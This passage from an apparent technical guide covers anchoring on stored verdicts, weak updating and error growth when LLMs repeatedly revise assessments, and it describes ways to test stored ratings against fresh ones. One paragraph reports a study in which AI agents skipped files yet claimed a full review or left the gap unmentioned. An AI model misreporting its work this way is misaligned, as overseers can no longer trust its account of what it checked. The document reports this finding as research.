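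The results were worse for numerical grades. In a test with GPT-4.1 on a single summarization task, the full metadata lowered the grade by 0.43 points with no special instruction, 0.46 with the warning and 0.63 with step-by-step reasoning. With the warning, the size of the prior score no longer affected the grade, but the grade still fell. A builder relying on a warning should test it on the model and type of verdict the system will use.

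### Other ways to reduce the pull

Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, tried a wider range of remedies on 100 estimation questions. In some questions, the model first answered whether a quantity was higher or lower than a given number, then estimated it. In others, the prompt mentioned an irrelevant number, such as a slot machine result. The researchers counted a question as anchored if the effect was large and statistically significant.

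Without any remedy, Llama 3.1 8B was anchored on 34.7% of questions and Qwen2.5 7B on 40.0%. Asking the models to refine their answers raised these figures to 38.4% and 48.0%. Giving them background knowledge raised Llama's to 50.5% and left Qwen's unchanged. The best remedy for Llama was to have it set out a standard for its answer before answering, which lowered its figure to 24.7%. The same method raised Qwen's slightly, to 40.8%.

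Asking the model to restate the old number may reduce anchoring. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested seven models on business decisions. Telling them to repeat every number in the prompt before answering reduced anchoring on all five anchoring problems, though with so few problems the result falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = .057).

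Another idea is to ask the model for several estimates and average them. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, showed models numbers described as the output of a random number generator, then asked them to estimate factual quantities. Jhang's index is 0 if the numbers had no effect and 1 if the estimates moved as far apart as the numbers did. Asking for five weighted estimates instead of one lowered the index from 0.946 to 0.338 for Qwen3 8B, which was badly anchored, but raised it from 0.039 to 0.197 for gpt-oss-120b, which was hardly anchored.

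Jhang's five estimates came from a single answer, so they could influence each other. Separate runs avoid that, and Murphy found that averaging up to five separate forecasts improved accuracy. But if every run starts from the same wrong estimate of 60, averaging reduces the effect of random differences between runs, but not their shared error.

Showing the model the reasons for its earlier verdict may also reduce anchoring. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), judge models had to predict another model's answer to a follow-up question, and they often mistakenly repeated that model's original answer. They generally made this mistake less often when they also saw the model's explanation. Predicting another model's answer is a different task from revising a rating, so this is only a hint that showing an earlier rating with its evidence does less harm than showing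 the rating alone.

### Whether reasoning models resist better

Models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer may rely less on an old number. Of the 11 models Huang and colleagues tested, the two reasoning models had the lowest rates of anchoring, with 22.0% for Qwen3-235B and 25.0% for DeepSeek-R1. But GPT-4o, which does not reason in this way, was close behind at 27.3%, and the models with much higher rates were mostly small, so size could explain much of the difference.

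Kraishan compared reasoning models with closely related models that do not reason, or with the same model with reasoning turned off. The reasoning versions were no less biased, and letting a model think for longer did not reliably reduce its bias. This comparison is a better test of reasoning itself, but its results are averaged over six biases, only one of which is anchoring. Some models also did little extra thinking. GPT-5.1 used about 117 reasoning tokens per question at every limit above zero.

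Reasoning does not reliably protect a model from anchoring. In Kapetanovic and colleagues' grading test, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had the third-largest drop among the eight models. Newer models seem better at ignoring plainly irrelevant numbers. In Jhang's test, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 both had small anchoring effects. But a stored rating looks relevant, so those models might give it more weight than a random number.

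*DERELAB* (2026) tested models on logic problems in which a new fact overturns an earlier conclusion. GPT-5-mini kept its first answer in about 2% of such cases, while Gemma 4 E4B kept it in 63.5% on one type of problem. GPT-5.1 kept it in 43.3% of cases on one type and 5.1% on another. These rates don't separate the influence of the earlier answer from a failure to work out the new one, but they show that a model can pass a test on one task and fail on a similar task.

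### How an earlier answer acts inside a model

An earlier verdict can affect a model's answer to a different question. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) asked 22 open-weight models pairs of yes-or-no questions about the same thing, such as "Is chess a sport?" and "Is chess mainly a hobby?" Armstrong put "Yes" or "No" in the model's first turn, as if it were the model's own answer, and measured how this changed the probability that the model would answer "Yes" to the next question.

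A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, and a direction is a fixed pattern of changes to those numbers. In every model, switching between "Yes" and "No" shifted the numbers along much the same direction, whatever the topic. Removing that direction eliminated at least 83% of the effect on the second answer, while removing a random direction left most of the effect in place.

Some of this influence may be sensible, since answers about the same thing should be consistent, but it could also spread an error across a record. If the model has stored "payment problems: yes" for the supplier, that answer may influence its judgment of the supplier's management, even if the two are largely unrelated. In one Qwen3 model, changing only the general instructions reversed the direction of the earlier answer's influence.

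Armstrong also found a way to remove most of the effect with little damage to general language ability in 18 of the 19 instruction-tuned models. But it changed two models' answers to questions asked in isolation. It also requires access to the model's internals, so people who use a model through a company's service can't apply it, though they can still leave a field out of a prompt.

Language models process text in successive layers. The layers where numerical anchors take effect differ between model families, so a finding about one family may not hold for another. Huang and colleagues traced the effect to the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B. Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, also found it mainly in the earlier layers of Llama models, but in the middle and later layers of Qwen2.5 models. Within each model, low and high anchors acted through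 largely the same pathways.

*Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) measured how much each part of the prompt contributed to the answers of six small, older models. A higher anchor usually raised the estimate, but the anchor's measured contribution did not always rise too. This kind of measurement could therefore miss an influence that comparing answers with and without the old verdict would reveal.

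### Weak response to new evidence

If a model's rating stays near its earlier 60 despite good news, the model may be responding too little to the news rather than anchoring on the 60. In that case, hiding the earlier rating won't help.

In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) built EvolveCast, a test made up of 1,613 pairs of questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and later news. A model forecasts once from the question alone and once, in a separate prompt, from the question and the news. The second prompt doesn't include the first forecast, so the model can't be anchored to it. The researchers compared the change between the two forecasts with the change in human forecasts on the site.

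Yuan and colleagues tested six models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The models' forecasts moved in the same direction as people's, or stayed the same when people's did, in only 22% to 35% of cases. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the models respond far too little to news. Giving the models all the news since the question opened made the two larger reasoning models worse, and adding the human forecast to the prompt did not measurably improve the results.

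The models did better when they only had to say whether the news should move the forecast up, down or not at all. The best one, a version of Llama 8B trained to reason, was right in 49% of cases, compared with 34% when the researchers inferred the direction by subtracting one forecast from the other. So part of the problem may be turning a sensible reaction into a number. A system could ask for the direction of change first, then check that the new rating agrees with it.

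The evidence that the updates are too small is weaker than the evidence that they are unreliable. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, points out that the EvolveCast paper does not directly compare the average size of the models' updates with the average size of people's. People may also have reacted to news that the models didn't receive.

### Why measured responsiveness can mislead

The wording of new evidence affects how much a model changes its probability estimate. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang gave models everyday statements, each followed by a sentence that made the statement more or less likely. All 15 model setups shifted their probabilities in the right direction, by 16.1 to 28.9 points on average. In 13 of them, introducing the sentence with "Someone said that" instead of "Here is something else you learned" reduced the shift by 2.0 to 8.9 points. A smaller response to hearsay can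 be reasonable, and Jhang doesn't say how large the shifts should have been.

"The log records a late delivery" and "a colleague reports a late delivery" may therefore lead to different ratings of the supplier. The record should describe each source accurately and consistently, so that changes in wording don't look like changes in risk.

The same study shows that asking for several estimates, a remedy for anchoring, can worsen a weak response to new evidence. Five weighted estimates made extreme probabilities less common in every setup, but in most they also reduced that response, by up to 13.7 points.

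The starting forecast matters too. Jenkins and Cardei (2026), in *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration*, gave seven models four levels of evidence about each of 40 questions, from none to a full briefing. They measured the average change per level in the probability of the outcome that later occurred. If a is that probability at the start and β is the slope of the line fitted through the four forecasts, then

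β ≤ 0.4 × (1 − a)

as long as the forecast never moves away from the truth. A model that starts at 0.5 can have a slope of at most 0.2, while one that starts at 0.9 can reach only 0.04. The second model may look stubborn when it was simply right from the start. Likewise, a supplier rating that began at the correct 30 should barely move when the next months bring nothing unusual.

Jenkins and Cardei also found that the results depended on whether the model writing the briefings had access to the outcomes of the questions. When it did, with instructions not to reveal them, the average probability of the true outcome rose from 0.521 to 0.687 across the four levels. When it did not, the average rose only from 0.519 to 0.566. The model with access may have chosen evidence that pointed to the answer, or the one without access may have produced weaker briefings. Anyone who writes test documents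 for a supplier rating should not know whether the supplier failed.

### Removing the probability and applying Bayes' rule

Murphy tested a more formal way to keep an old forecast from influencing how a model reads new evidence. The forecasting agent's summary of evidence stays in the prompt, but software removes the current probability from it. The model then rates, from 0 to 10, how typical the new search results would be if the answer to the question were yes. In a separate call, it does the same for no. If these ratings are r(1) and r(0), and p is the probability of yes, software calculates

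log odds(new p) = log odds(old p) + α × log[(r(1) + 0.5) / (r(0) + 0.5)]

The odds are p / (1 − p), and the added 0.5 prevents a rating of zero from producing an infinite change. The weight α is normally below 1 to reduce the effect of each batch of evidence, because different batches often repeat the same facts.

Suppose the stored forecast gives the supplier a 20% chance of failing, or odds of 0.25. The model rates the new invoices 6 assuming the supplier will fail and 2 assuming it won't. Adding 0.5 to each rating gives a ratio of 6.5 / 2.5 = 2.6. With α at 0.35, multiplying the odds by 2.6^0.35, or about 1.4, gives new odds of about 0.35, which is a probability of 26%.

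On 80 questions with the same evidence, the best version of the formal method scored 65.73 on the Brier Index. Murphy's usual method, in which the model sees its earlier belief and writes the new probability itself, scored 70.38. A forecast that ignored all the evidence scored 63.08. The formal method did worse than the usual one even though it had a slight advantage, because Murphy tuned α on these same questions.

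The formal method hid the earlier probability, but it also replaced the model's overall judgment with rough ratings and a formula, so this doesn't show that hiding a probability is harmful. A cleaner test would have the model write the new probability in both conditions and change only whether it saw the old one.

The formula would also not correct an error in the old probability. Software adds the old log odds in full, so any error in them carries over unchanged. Hiding the old probability from the model only keeps it from biasing how the model reads the new evidence.

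### When the old verdict is useful

The strongest reason to show the model its old verdict is that it may be all that remains of the earlier evidence. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) tested gpt-oss-120B with numerical anchors, which typically had no effect on general-knowledge questions. But when the questions were about invented quantities, the model practically repeated the anchor. The paper notes that this may be rational, because the anchor was the only information available. The same would be true of an earlier rating of 60 shown without the evidence behind it.

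Showing the model its earlier verdict can also make its ratings more stable. With Murphy's belief states, the typical spread between repeated forecasts on prediction-market questions fell from 9.4 to 3.0 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 10.5 to 3.2 for Gemini 3 Flash.

Stability is useful because nobody will know when to act if the supplier's rating goes from 45 to 60 to 40 with no news. But a rating that always returns to 60 is stable even if 60 is wrong. The extra stability from showing the model its earlier verdict is worth having only if fresh assessments of the same evidence tend to agree with that verdict.

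A verdict from an independent source deserves more weight than the model's own earlier verdict. Murphy found that including the market's forecast in the prompt substantially improved accuracy. The market's forecast reflects information that the model may not have, whereas the model's earlier rating may come from documents already in the prompt.

### Judging the evidence first

The system should hide the earlier rating when the prompt contains the whole source record, because the rating then adds little evidence and can distort the new one. Without the source record, the system has to show the rating, preferably with its date and a note that nobody has checked it.

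The usual record falls in between and consists of dated statements and links. Software can hide the earlier rating of 60 but keep the statements. Some of the old judgment will remain, because a statement such as "the supplier may be short of cash" is partly a verdict. If the record still gives the claim amount as 2,000,000, the model will probably return a high rating whether or not it is shown the 60.

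One possible compromise is to call the model twice. In the first call, the model receives the statements and the new documents, with no old rating and no mention that this is a re-evaluation. It returns a rating with reasons, which software stores. In the second call, the model also receives the old rating and must explain any difference by citing specific evidence. If it moves its rating back towards the old one without citing such evidence, the software keeps the rating from the first call.

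None of the experiments described here had a model make a fresh judgment before seeing its old verdict. Kapetanovic and colleagues only compared showing the old verdict with hiding it. Huang and colleagues had models set a standard before answering, but the anchor was already in the prompt. Armstrong's results suggest that a model's fresh rating would influence its final one. This could offset the influence of the old rating, but it could also tie the final rating to a poor first reading. A builder should therefore compare three versions (old rating shown from the start, hidden, or shown after a fresh rating) on cases with known answers, including some where the old rating is right.

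Software could also combine the two ratings without a second call:

final rating = w × old rating + (1 − w) × fresh rating

where w is a weight between 0 and 1. This makes sense when both ratings are somewhat erratic readings of the same evidence. It works badly when they disagree about a fact. Suppose the model rereads the letter and returns 30, while the stored rating is 60. With w at 0.5, the final rating is 45, which keeps half of the mistake. Someone should open the letter instead, and find out whether the claim is for 200,000 or 2,000,000.

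## How errors grow over a series of updates

If every update halved the 30-point error in the supplier's rating, less than half a point would remain after six updates. But most updates don't include a second look at the letter, so they may remove far less of the error. A simple model shows the effect over a year or more.

### A model with two numbers

Let e(t) be the error after update t, such as the number of points by which the supplier's rating is too high. Then

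e(t) = a × e(t−1) + b

Here a is the carry-over factor and b is the bias that each update adds, even when the stored rating was right. A model that always finds routine invoices slightly worrying has a positive b. Applying the formula t times gives

e(t) = a^t × e(0) + b × (1 + a + a² + ... + a^(t−1))

If a is below 1, the original error fades and the sum in brackets approaches 1 / (1 − a), so the rating's error settles at b / (1 − a), whatever it was at the start. If a is exactly 1, the original error stays in full and each update adds another b. If a is above 1, the error grows by more with each update.

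The table starts from the supplier's error of 30 points.

| Carry-over factor | After 6 updates, b = 0 | After 12 updates, b = 0 | After 12 updates, b = 1 | In the long run, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 7.9 | 2.1 | 6.7 | 5 |
| 0.95 | 22.1 | 16.2 | 25.4 | 20 |
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 42 | 1 point more each update |
| 1.05 | 40.2 | 53.9 | 69.8 | The top of the scale |

After one update, a factor of 0.8 reduces a 30-point error to 24 points and a factor of 0.95 reduces it to 28.5, a difference few reviewers would notice. But the error takes about three updates to halve with a factor of 0.8, and more than 13 with a factor of 0.95. A bias of one point in each monthly update is just as hard to notice in any single month. With a factor of 0.95, it eventually makes the rating 20 points too high, even if the first rating was perfect.

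### What pushes the factor towards 1

Suppose each update gives the new month's documents a weight of k and the stored rating a weight of 1 − k. If the documents on their own point to the right rating, the carry-over factor is 1 − k, or 0.8 when k is 0.2.

Now suppose the stored rating also affects how the model reads the documents. For every point of existing error, they seem c points worse than they are. The carry-over factor becomes

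a = 1 − k × (1 − c)

With k still at 0.2, a c of 0.75 raises the factor from 0.8 to 0.95. If c is 1, the error never fades, and if c is above 1, the error grows. Hiding the old rating while the model reads the new documents is meant to reduce c. No one has measured c for a rating like the supplier's.

The model may also judge the documents d points too risky, whatever the stored rating is. Then b is k × d, and the lasting bias is d / (1 − c). The table uses a d of 5, which gives a lasting bias of 5 points when c is 0 and 20 points when c is 0.75. Giving new documents more weight makes an old error fade sooner, but it doesn't change the lasting bias, which doesn't depend on k.

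Unlike correction, fading also weakens justified warnings. If the claim really had been for 2,000,000, a run of quiet months would weaken the warning just as fast as if it were false. A low carry-over factor therefore helps only if the old information has become less relevant.

### An error that nothing contradicts

The supplier's record contains both the rating and the statement about the claim. If the model never sees the letter again and no other document gives the amount, nothing corrects the figure of 2,000,000. Each month, the false statement makes a rating of 60 seem right. In the formula, d is then 30, so the rating stays 30 points too high even if the old rating has no influence and the new documents get a large weight.

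In *MemDoctor*, Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested how an error in stored notes affects later answers. They used an assistant that stores notes on conversations containing text and images, and picked questions it answered correctly. They removed or changed the relevant fact in its notes, let all later merges run, and asked the questions again. Any change to the notes can alter what the model writes later, so they also ran each test with a harmless edit that only reordered sentences.

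These errors did the most harm when no other note held the fact. Across all the tests, 267 answers became wrong after a planted error. Restoring only the damaged fact at the end fixed 209 of them, so the original mistake usually still caused the wrong answer after all the merges. Another 55 changed by chance or also went wrong with the harmless edit.

A later merge can sometimes restore the right fact. If each month there is a 5% chance that a document mentions the true amount of the supplier's claim and the model corrects the record, 54% of such errors remain after twelve months. Each rating is then off by either 30 points or nothing. The average error over many suppliers is 16.2 points, the same as with a steady carry-over factor of 0.95, but it poorly predicts the error a reviewer will find in any one file.

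### One wrong subtotal in a chain

Kwon extended the planted-error test to a chain of updates. At each step, the model is given one more purchase and reports the running total. At the first step, it also receives a subtotal that is $7 too high. After each step, a program compresses the session into a note of at most 200 characters, which is all the model has at the next step. After the last step, the model receives a correction and has to give the true total.

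Each note keeps either the running total or the purchases, but not both. Each cell below gives the result for Llama 3.1 8B, then for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Steps in the chain | Wrong totals, when notes keep the total | Final total corrected, when notes keep the total | Final total corrected, when notes keep the purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 / 0.8 | 12% / 19% | 100% / 100% |
| 2 | 1.5 / 1.4 | 17% / 12% | 88% / 100% |
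| 4 | 3.0 / 3.0 | 8% / 0% | 75% / 69% |
| 8 | 7.3 / 7.0 | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

In the longest chains, the one planted error made about seven of the eight totals wrong, counting the first. Chains without a planted error had no wrong totals at any length, so passing the note along did not cause errors by itself. In the model, b was 0 and a was close to 1.

The number of wrong answers can grow without the error getting larger. If the model adds correctly, every total is off by the same $7. Kwon calls the result a cascade, but it is evidence that errors persist, not that they compound.

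When the notes kept the purchases, the model typically got only the first total wrong and then added everything up again, so the carry-over factor was 0. This lasted only while the full list fitted into 200 characters. Once the list was longer, the program dropped the earliest purchases, and neither model could recover the total. The percentages are rough because they come from only 24 chains for Llama and 16 for Sonnet, but both models failed completely at eight steps.

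A larger limit only postpones the problem. If the supplier's record has room for 120 statements and gains ten a month, it will be full after a year. Kwon's rule drops the oldest entries first, so the January claim would be among the first removed. A rule that ranks entries by importance could keep it longer.

### Documents that models edit again and again

Kwon's chains added no new errors because each step needed only one simple sum. Harder updates can introduce errors even when nobody plants one. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) measured such errors in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, using DELEGATE-52, a set of 310 work environments from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. Each environment contains real documents and five to ten editing tasks.

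Every task comes with its reverse. For example, the model splits a non-profit's ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back into a single ledger in date order in a new session. A perfect editor would reproduce the original ledger, so no one has to write a correct answer for comparison. Software written for each field compares the contents of the two versions and scores the match. In a recipe, changing 200 grams of butter to 800 lowers the score a lot, while writing 0.2 kilograms instead of 200 grams doesn't lower it at all.

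The researchers chained ten of these round trips, for a total of 20 interactions. All 19 models damaged the documents, and the average loss was 50%. The three best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4, ended with scores of 80.9, 73.1 and 71.5 out of 100, an average loss of about 25%. Models are improving quickly, though. GPT-4o, which is 16 months older than GPT 5.4, scored 14.7.

Scores after two interactions were a poor guide to final scores. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost tied at that point (91.5 and 91.1), but GPT 5 ended at 48.3 and Kimi K2.5 at 64.1. Document length also mattered more over time. Each extra 1,000 tokens lowered GPT 5.4's score by about 0.7 points after two interactions and 3.6 after 20. If a supplier's record grows every month, later updates may therefore damage it more than earlier ones.

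### Testing a constant rate of loss

If every interaction destroyed the same share of what was left, a 25% loss over 20 interactions would mean

1 − 0.75^(1/20) ≈ 0.014

or 1.4% per interaction. It is tempting to use this figure to predict the damage after any number of updates, but the data don't support that.

The average loss slows down over a series of interactions. The three best models lost about 18 points in the first ten interactions and only 7 in the next ten. In a longer test with GPT 5.4, the measured score ended up very far from the score predicted by a constant loss rate of 1.6%, which was chosen to match the score at 20 interactions.

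| Interactions | Score with a constant rate | Measured score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 85.4 | 79.7 |
| 20 | 72.9 | 72.9 |
| 50 | 45.4 | 66.2 |
| 100 | 20.6 | 58.7 |

The decline probably slows partly because the longer test reused the same few edits, and models do less new damage when they repeat an edit. In a separate comparison, GPT 5.4 scored 87.1 after ten round trips of a single edit and 66.9 after ten round trips of varied ones. Some documents may also be much more fragile than others. If the fragile ones are badly damaged early, the average falls fast at first and then more slowly.

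The flattening probably occurred because the models added fewer new errors over time, so b fell while the carry-over factor a stayed close to 1. A carry-over factor below 1 could also produce flattening, but it would mean that old errors were being corrected. This is unlikely because the model never sees the original document again and could restore a lost figure only by inferring it from the rest.

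A constant rate describes a single document even less well. Laban and colleagues counted a round trip as a critical failure if it lowered the score by at least ten points. If every interaction lowered the score by 1.4%, no round trip would lower it by more than three points. But critical failures accounted for 81 to 86% of the damage done by the three best models. Many documents had no critical failures. Over 20 interactions, at least one occurred in 38% of Gemini's runs, 50% of Claude's and 55% of GPT 5.4's.

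The simple model can account for this by letting b vary from one update to the next. Suppose one supplier rating gains a point of error every month, while another has a 5% chance each month of gaining 20. The average b is 1 in both cases, and with a at 0.95 the average error settles at 20 points. In the second case, the errors of individual ratings have a standard deviation of about 14 points. Checking a single update in that case will usually find nothing wrong, because 19 out of 20 add no error.

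The type of damage affects how easy it is to notice. Deleted content accounted for 70 to 73% of the damage done by the weak models GPT-4o and GPT 5 Nano, but 22 to 27% for Claude 4.6 Opus and Sonnet. The rest was content that was still there but wrong, and a check on the length of the text would miss most of it.

These figures shouldn't be applied directly to a monthly assessment, because many of the edits reorganize a whole document, which is much harder than adding a late delivery to a list. For the same reason, the test gives little evidence about patches. GPT 5.4 scored slightly lower with tools for editing files and running code (68.3) than without them (71.5), but it often used the tools to write out files itself.

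Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test and notes that production systems can reduce the damage by checking the model's work. It also reports an average loss of less than 1% for Python code. Builders would have to measure b on their own system's updates.

### Repeated summaries and an archive

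The 25% loss comes from edits that are supposed to preserve everything. A summary has to leave things out, so summarizing repeatedly could do more harm. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (Colaco and Lahjouji, 2026) surveys ways of compressing what a model has read. It treats compression as a problem in rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory about how much accuracy one must give up to store data in less space.

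Some researchers predict that when a model repeatedly replaces its memory with a summary, errors will grow faster than linearly with the number of summaries. They expect errors to stay constant if the model can search an archive of the original text.

One test used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, to read a long document in chunks. The document had twelve facts spread through it. In one version, the model regularly overwrote its memory with a new summary. In the other, the chunks stayed in an archive, and the system retrieved the relevant one for each question. Recall with the archive was about 0.95 regardless of how often compression took place. With repeated summaries, recall was between 0.33 and 0.56, and it was lowest when the model summarized most often.

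This is good evidence for keeping an archive, at least with a small model and facts that are easy to look up. The archive holds the entire document, so the comparison is not between systems with equal storage. The setup matches a system that keeps its source record and retrieves one letter when needed.

The test does not establish faster-than-linear growth. Summarizing more often did more harm at the extreme, but the reported range doesn't show that each additional summary did more harm than the one before. Simple forgetting would produce the opposite pattern. If each summary keeps a share r of the facts, the share lost after n summaries is

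1 − r^n

If each summary keeps a fraction r = 0.9 of the facts in the previous one, the first summary loses 10% of the original facts and the tenth loses about 4%, because fewer are left to lose. Errors could still grow faster for a while if the model draws new conclusions from wrong or incomplete facts, or if a vague summary makes the next one worse.

The prediction doesn't follow from the survey's main formula either. For a memory of B bits that is too small for the task, the formula says that

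error probability ≥ (H − B − 1) / log₂ N

where H is the uncertainty about the answer in bits, given the question, and N is the number of possible answers. This sets a minimum error for a memory of a given size. The number of summaries doesn't appear in it, so the formula can't determine how fast errors grow from one summary to the next. Testing the prediction would require many more facts, several models, and measurements after each summary in a long series.

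### What the simple model leaves out

If a and b are fixed and a is positive, the error always moves in one direction. At least one of them must therefore change over time to reproduce the pattern in which the agents' lessons first improved performance and then harmed it. Even the running mean has a carry-over factor that changes, since it equals (t − 1) / t at item t. An error of 30 in the first item shrinks to 2.5 after twelve items, while a new error at that point would fade much more slowly.

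Mistakes that cancel out also don't show up in a single error figure. Laban and colleagues assume that a second edit will rarely undo the first one's mistake by accident, which is plausible for a ledger with hundreds of entries but less safe for one rating. Suppose the inflated claim adds 30 points to the supplier's rating, while a missing report of unpaid wages takes 30 away. The rating is right, but the record contains two serious mistakes. If an auditor corrects only the claim, the rating becomes 30 points too low.

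Random errors that average zero still make individual ratings unreliable. If each update adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 5 points, the ratings end up with a standard deviation of about 8 points when a is 0.8 and 16 when a is 0.95. The average bias is zero in both cases, so an audit of the average alone would miss the problem.

The model also treats the new documents as given, although an error can change which documents arrive. An agent that believes the supplier is in trouble may search for lawsuits and unpaid bills rather than new orders. If it finds mostly bad news and doesn't account for how it searched, the error can grow even though each document is genuine and the agent reads it correctly.

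A wrong rating can also lead to its own correction. A risk rating of 60 might prompt someone to reread the file and find the misread letter. A supplier wrongly rated at 10 may never get that review, so an error that makes a supplier look safe could last much longer than one that makes it look risky.

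## Testing a stored assessment against a fresh one

The carry-over factor and the bias of each update vary between systems, so builders have to measure them in their own systems. The basic method is to recompute some assessments from the source record and compare them with the stored ones. But fresh assessments contain mistakes too, so builders can't tell from a difference alone which one is wrong.

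### Making a fair comparison

A fresh assessment of the supplier should use every document that the stored rating of 60 was meant to cover and none that arrived later. The prompt should leave out that rating, any summaries the model wrote earlier, and any mention of a re-evaluation. The rubric and the permitted answers should match those used in the updates.

Changing the prompt's wording or the model can change an assessment. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models choose the better of two answers. Switching between two prompts with the same meaning changed the models' majority choice in 25% of the cases tested. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, found that average scores on a ten-point scale differed by about two points depending on the model.

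If a newer model writes the fresh assessment, the comparison mixes the effect of updating with the effect of changing models. The old model isn't always available, however. A Gemini version that Ayyagari had planned to test disappeared from the platform during the study. When the old model is unavailable, the tester can replay the whole series of updates with the new model and compare the result with that model's own fresh assessment.

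Each fresh assessment also needs several runs. Ayyagari recommends at least five for published rankings of models, which is a reasonable starting point here. Response caching has to be off, or the service may return a copy of its first answer.

### Details missed in long inputs

A model can have the whole source record in its prompt and still overlook the letter. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested 26 models on questions about documents, and all of them did worse with 128,000 tokens of input than with 32,000. The median loss was 10.4 percentage points. In *General Decision Models* (2026), three recent models were least accurate when the relevant sentence was near the middle of the input, even though the inputs were only 4,000 to 16,000 tokens long. Changing the order of the documents between fresh runs keeps the letter from being in the middle every time.

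Language models are better at finding a fact than at keeping track of a quantity that changes. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) gave models long lists of operations, such as adding coins to piles and swapping the piles, and asked for the final state. With 512,000 tokens of input, leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google recalled facts almost perfectly, but on three of the tracking tasks they often did no better than simple baselines such as guessing. The researchers told the models not to rely on code, which would have made these tasks easy. The total of all open claims in a supplier's file also changes over years of amendments and settlements, so software should calculate it.

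An agent that chooses which files to open may not read the whole record. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review sets of files that fitted into their context windows. In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, it claimed to have reviewed everything or didn't mention the gap. Agents reported planted defects 83.2% of the time when they had read all the relevant lines, and 1.8% of the time otherwise. For a fresh assessment, software should put the documents in the prompt or check the log to see which ones the agent opened.

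### Full text against compressed input

Whether full text is the best input depends on the task. *Scaling Multi-Document Event Summarization* (Pratapa and Mitamura, 2025) compared four ways for open-weight models to summarize collections of about 100 documents. The model could read everything at once, read only the documents a search ranked most relevant, revise a running summary document by document, or summarize each document and merge the summaries.

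In most settings, full text and search produced the summaries that best matched the content of reference summaries. Pratapa also compared the summaries for 62 collections without knowing which method had produced each summary. The table shows how often Pratapa judged each method's summary the best or worst of the four, with ties allowed.

| Method | Rated best | Rated worst |
|---|---|---|
| Search, then summarize | 45 | 4 |
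| Full text | 28 | 10 |
| Running summary | 18 | 21 |
| Separate summaries, then merge | 13 | 44 |

These collections came with a specific question, which makes searching easier. A search for signs that a supplier may fail, by contrast, could miss a routine letter about a contract.

The running summaries often contained important facts at an intermediate stage but lost them later, when the model focused on less important material. The best intermediate texts even covered more of the expected content than the summaries written from the full text. That comparison favors the intermediate texts, because the researchers used the reference summary to pick the best one, which a working system can't do. Still, it shows that reading everything once misses facts that a closer reading finds. An important audit could therefore include a second fresh assessment, in which the model lists the relevant facts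 in each document separately and then rates the supplier from the combined list.

### Variation between runs

A model's verdicts can vary between runs even at temperature zero, a setting meant to remove randomness from its answers. Ayyagari had four models judge the same answers ten times at this setting. Verdicts flipped at rates from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 9.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro was about 5% overall, but about 40% in the cases where its verdict varied at all. Overall rankings were much steadier than single verdicts, at least with Gemini as the judge. Likewise, an average over hundreds of suppliers can be reliable even if individual borderline ratings are not.

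Repeatability also depended on the model in other tests. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had three models grade 15 Thai bar-exam items three times each. Agreement between a model's repeated grades was 0.998 for Claude 4.6 Opus, 0.945 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.877 for GPT-5.4 Pro, where 1 means perfect agreement. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a model that applied a grading rubric twice gave the same verdict on 71 of 82 items.

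Close cases may need many runs. In Yagubyan's test, an average of 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority verdict for the same question. A majority vote needed 11 runs on average to have a 95% chance of matching the result of 50 runs. The test was hard because the answers were deliberately close in quality, their order varied and the temperature was not zero.

If a model gives one verdict 86% of the time and the other 14% of the time, two runs will disagree 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14), not 14%. The simplest way to measure this disagreement is to run the fresh assessment twice on every case in the sample and count the cases where the verdicts differ.

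Agents that do their own research vary more, because each run may find different evidence. In one of Murphy's examples, five runs of the forecasting agent all started at 50%, but their forecasts soon had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points.

### Errors the model makes every time

Repeating a run doesn't help if the model misreads the letter the same way each time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, looked for wrong answers that a model repeated in all 15 further samples. In the Qwen and Llama families, larger models made fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many that stayed the same. When errors stayed the same, a method that looks for disagreement between samples detected them about as well as guessing would.

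A model from another family may catch some of these errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B consistently gave a wrong answer. Those were trivia and science questions with many possible wrong answers, however. In Kapetanovic and colleagues' compliance test, which had only three labels, GPT-4.1 repeated most of the old classifier's errors. Agreement between two models is therefore weaker evidence when there are few possible verdicts, and some cases still need a person to read the source record.

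### Recomputing a random sample

The first test estimates how often stored and fresh assessments disagree in normal use.

1. Draw assessments at random from the whole store, including those that nobody has questioned.
2. Make at least two fresh assessments of each.
3. Decide in advance what counts as a difference, such as a gap of more than ten points or a different risk category.
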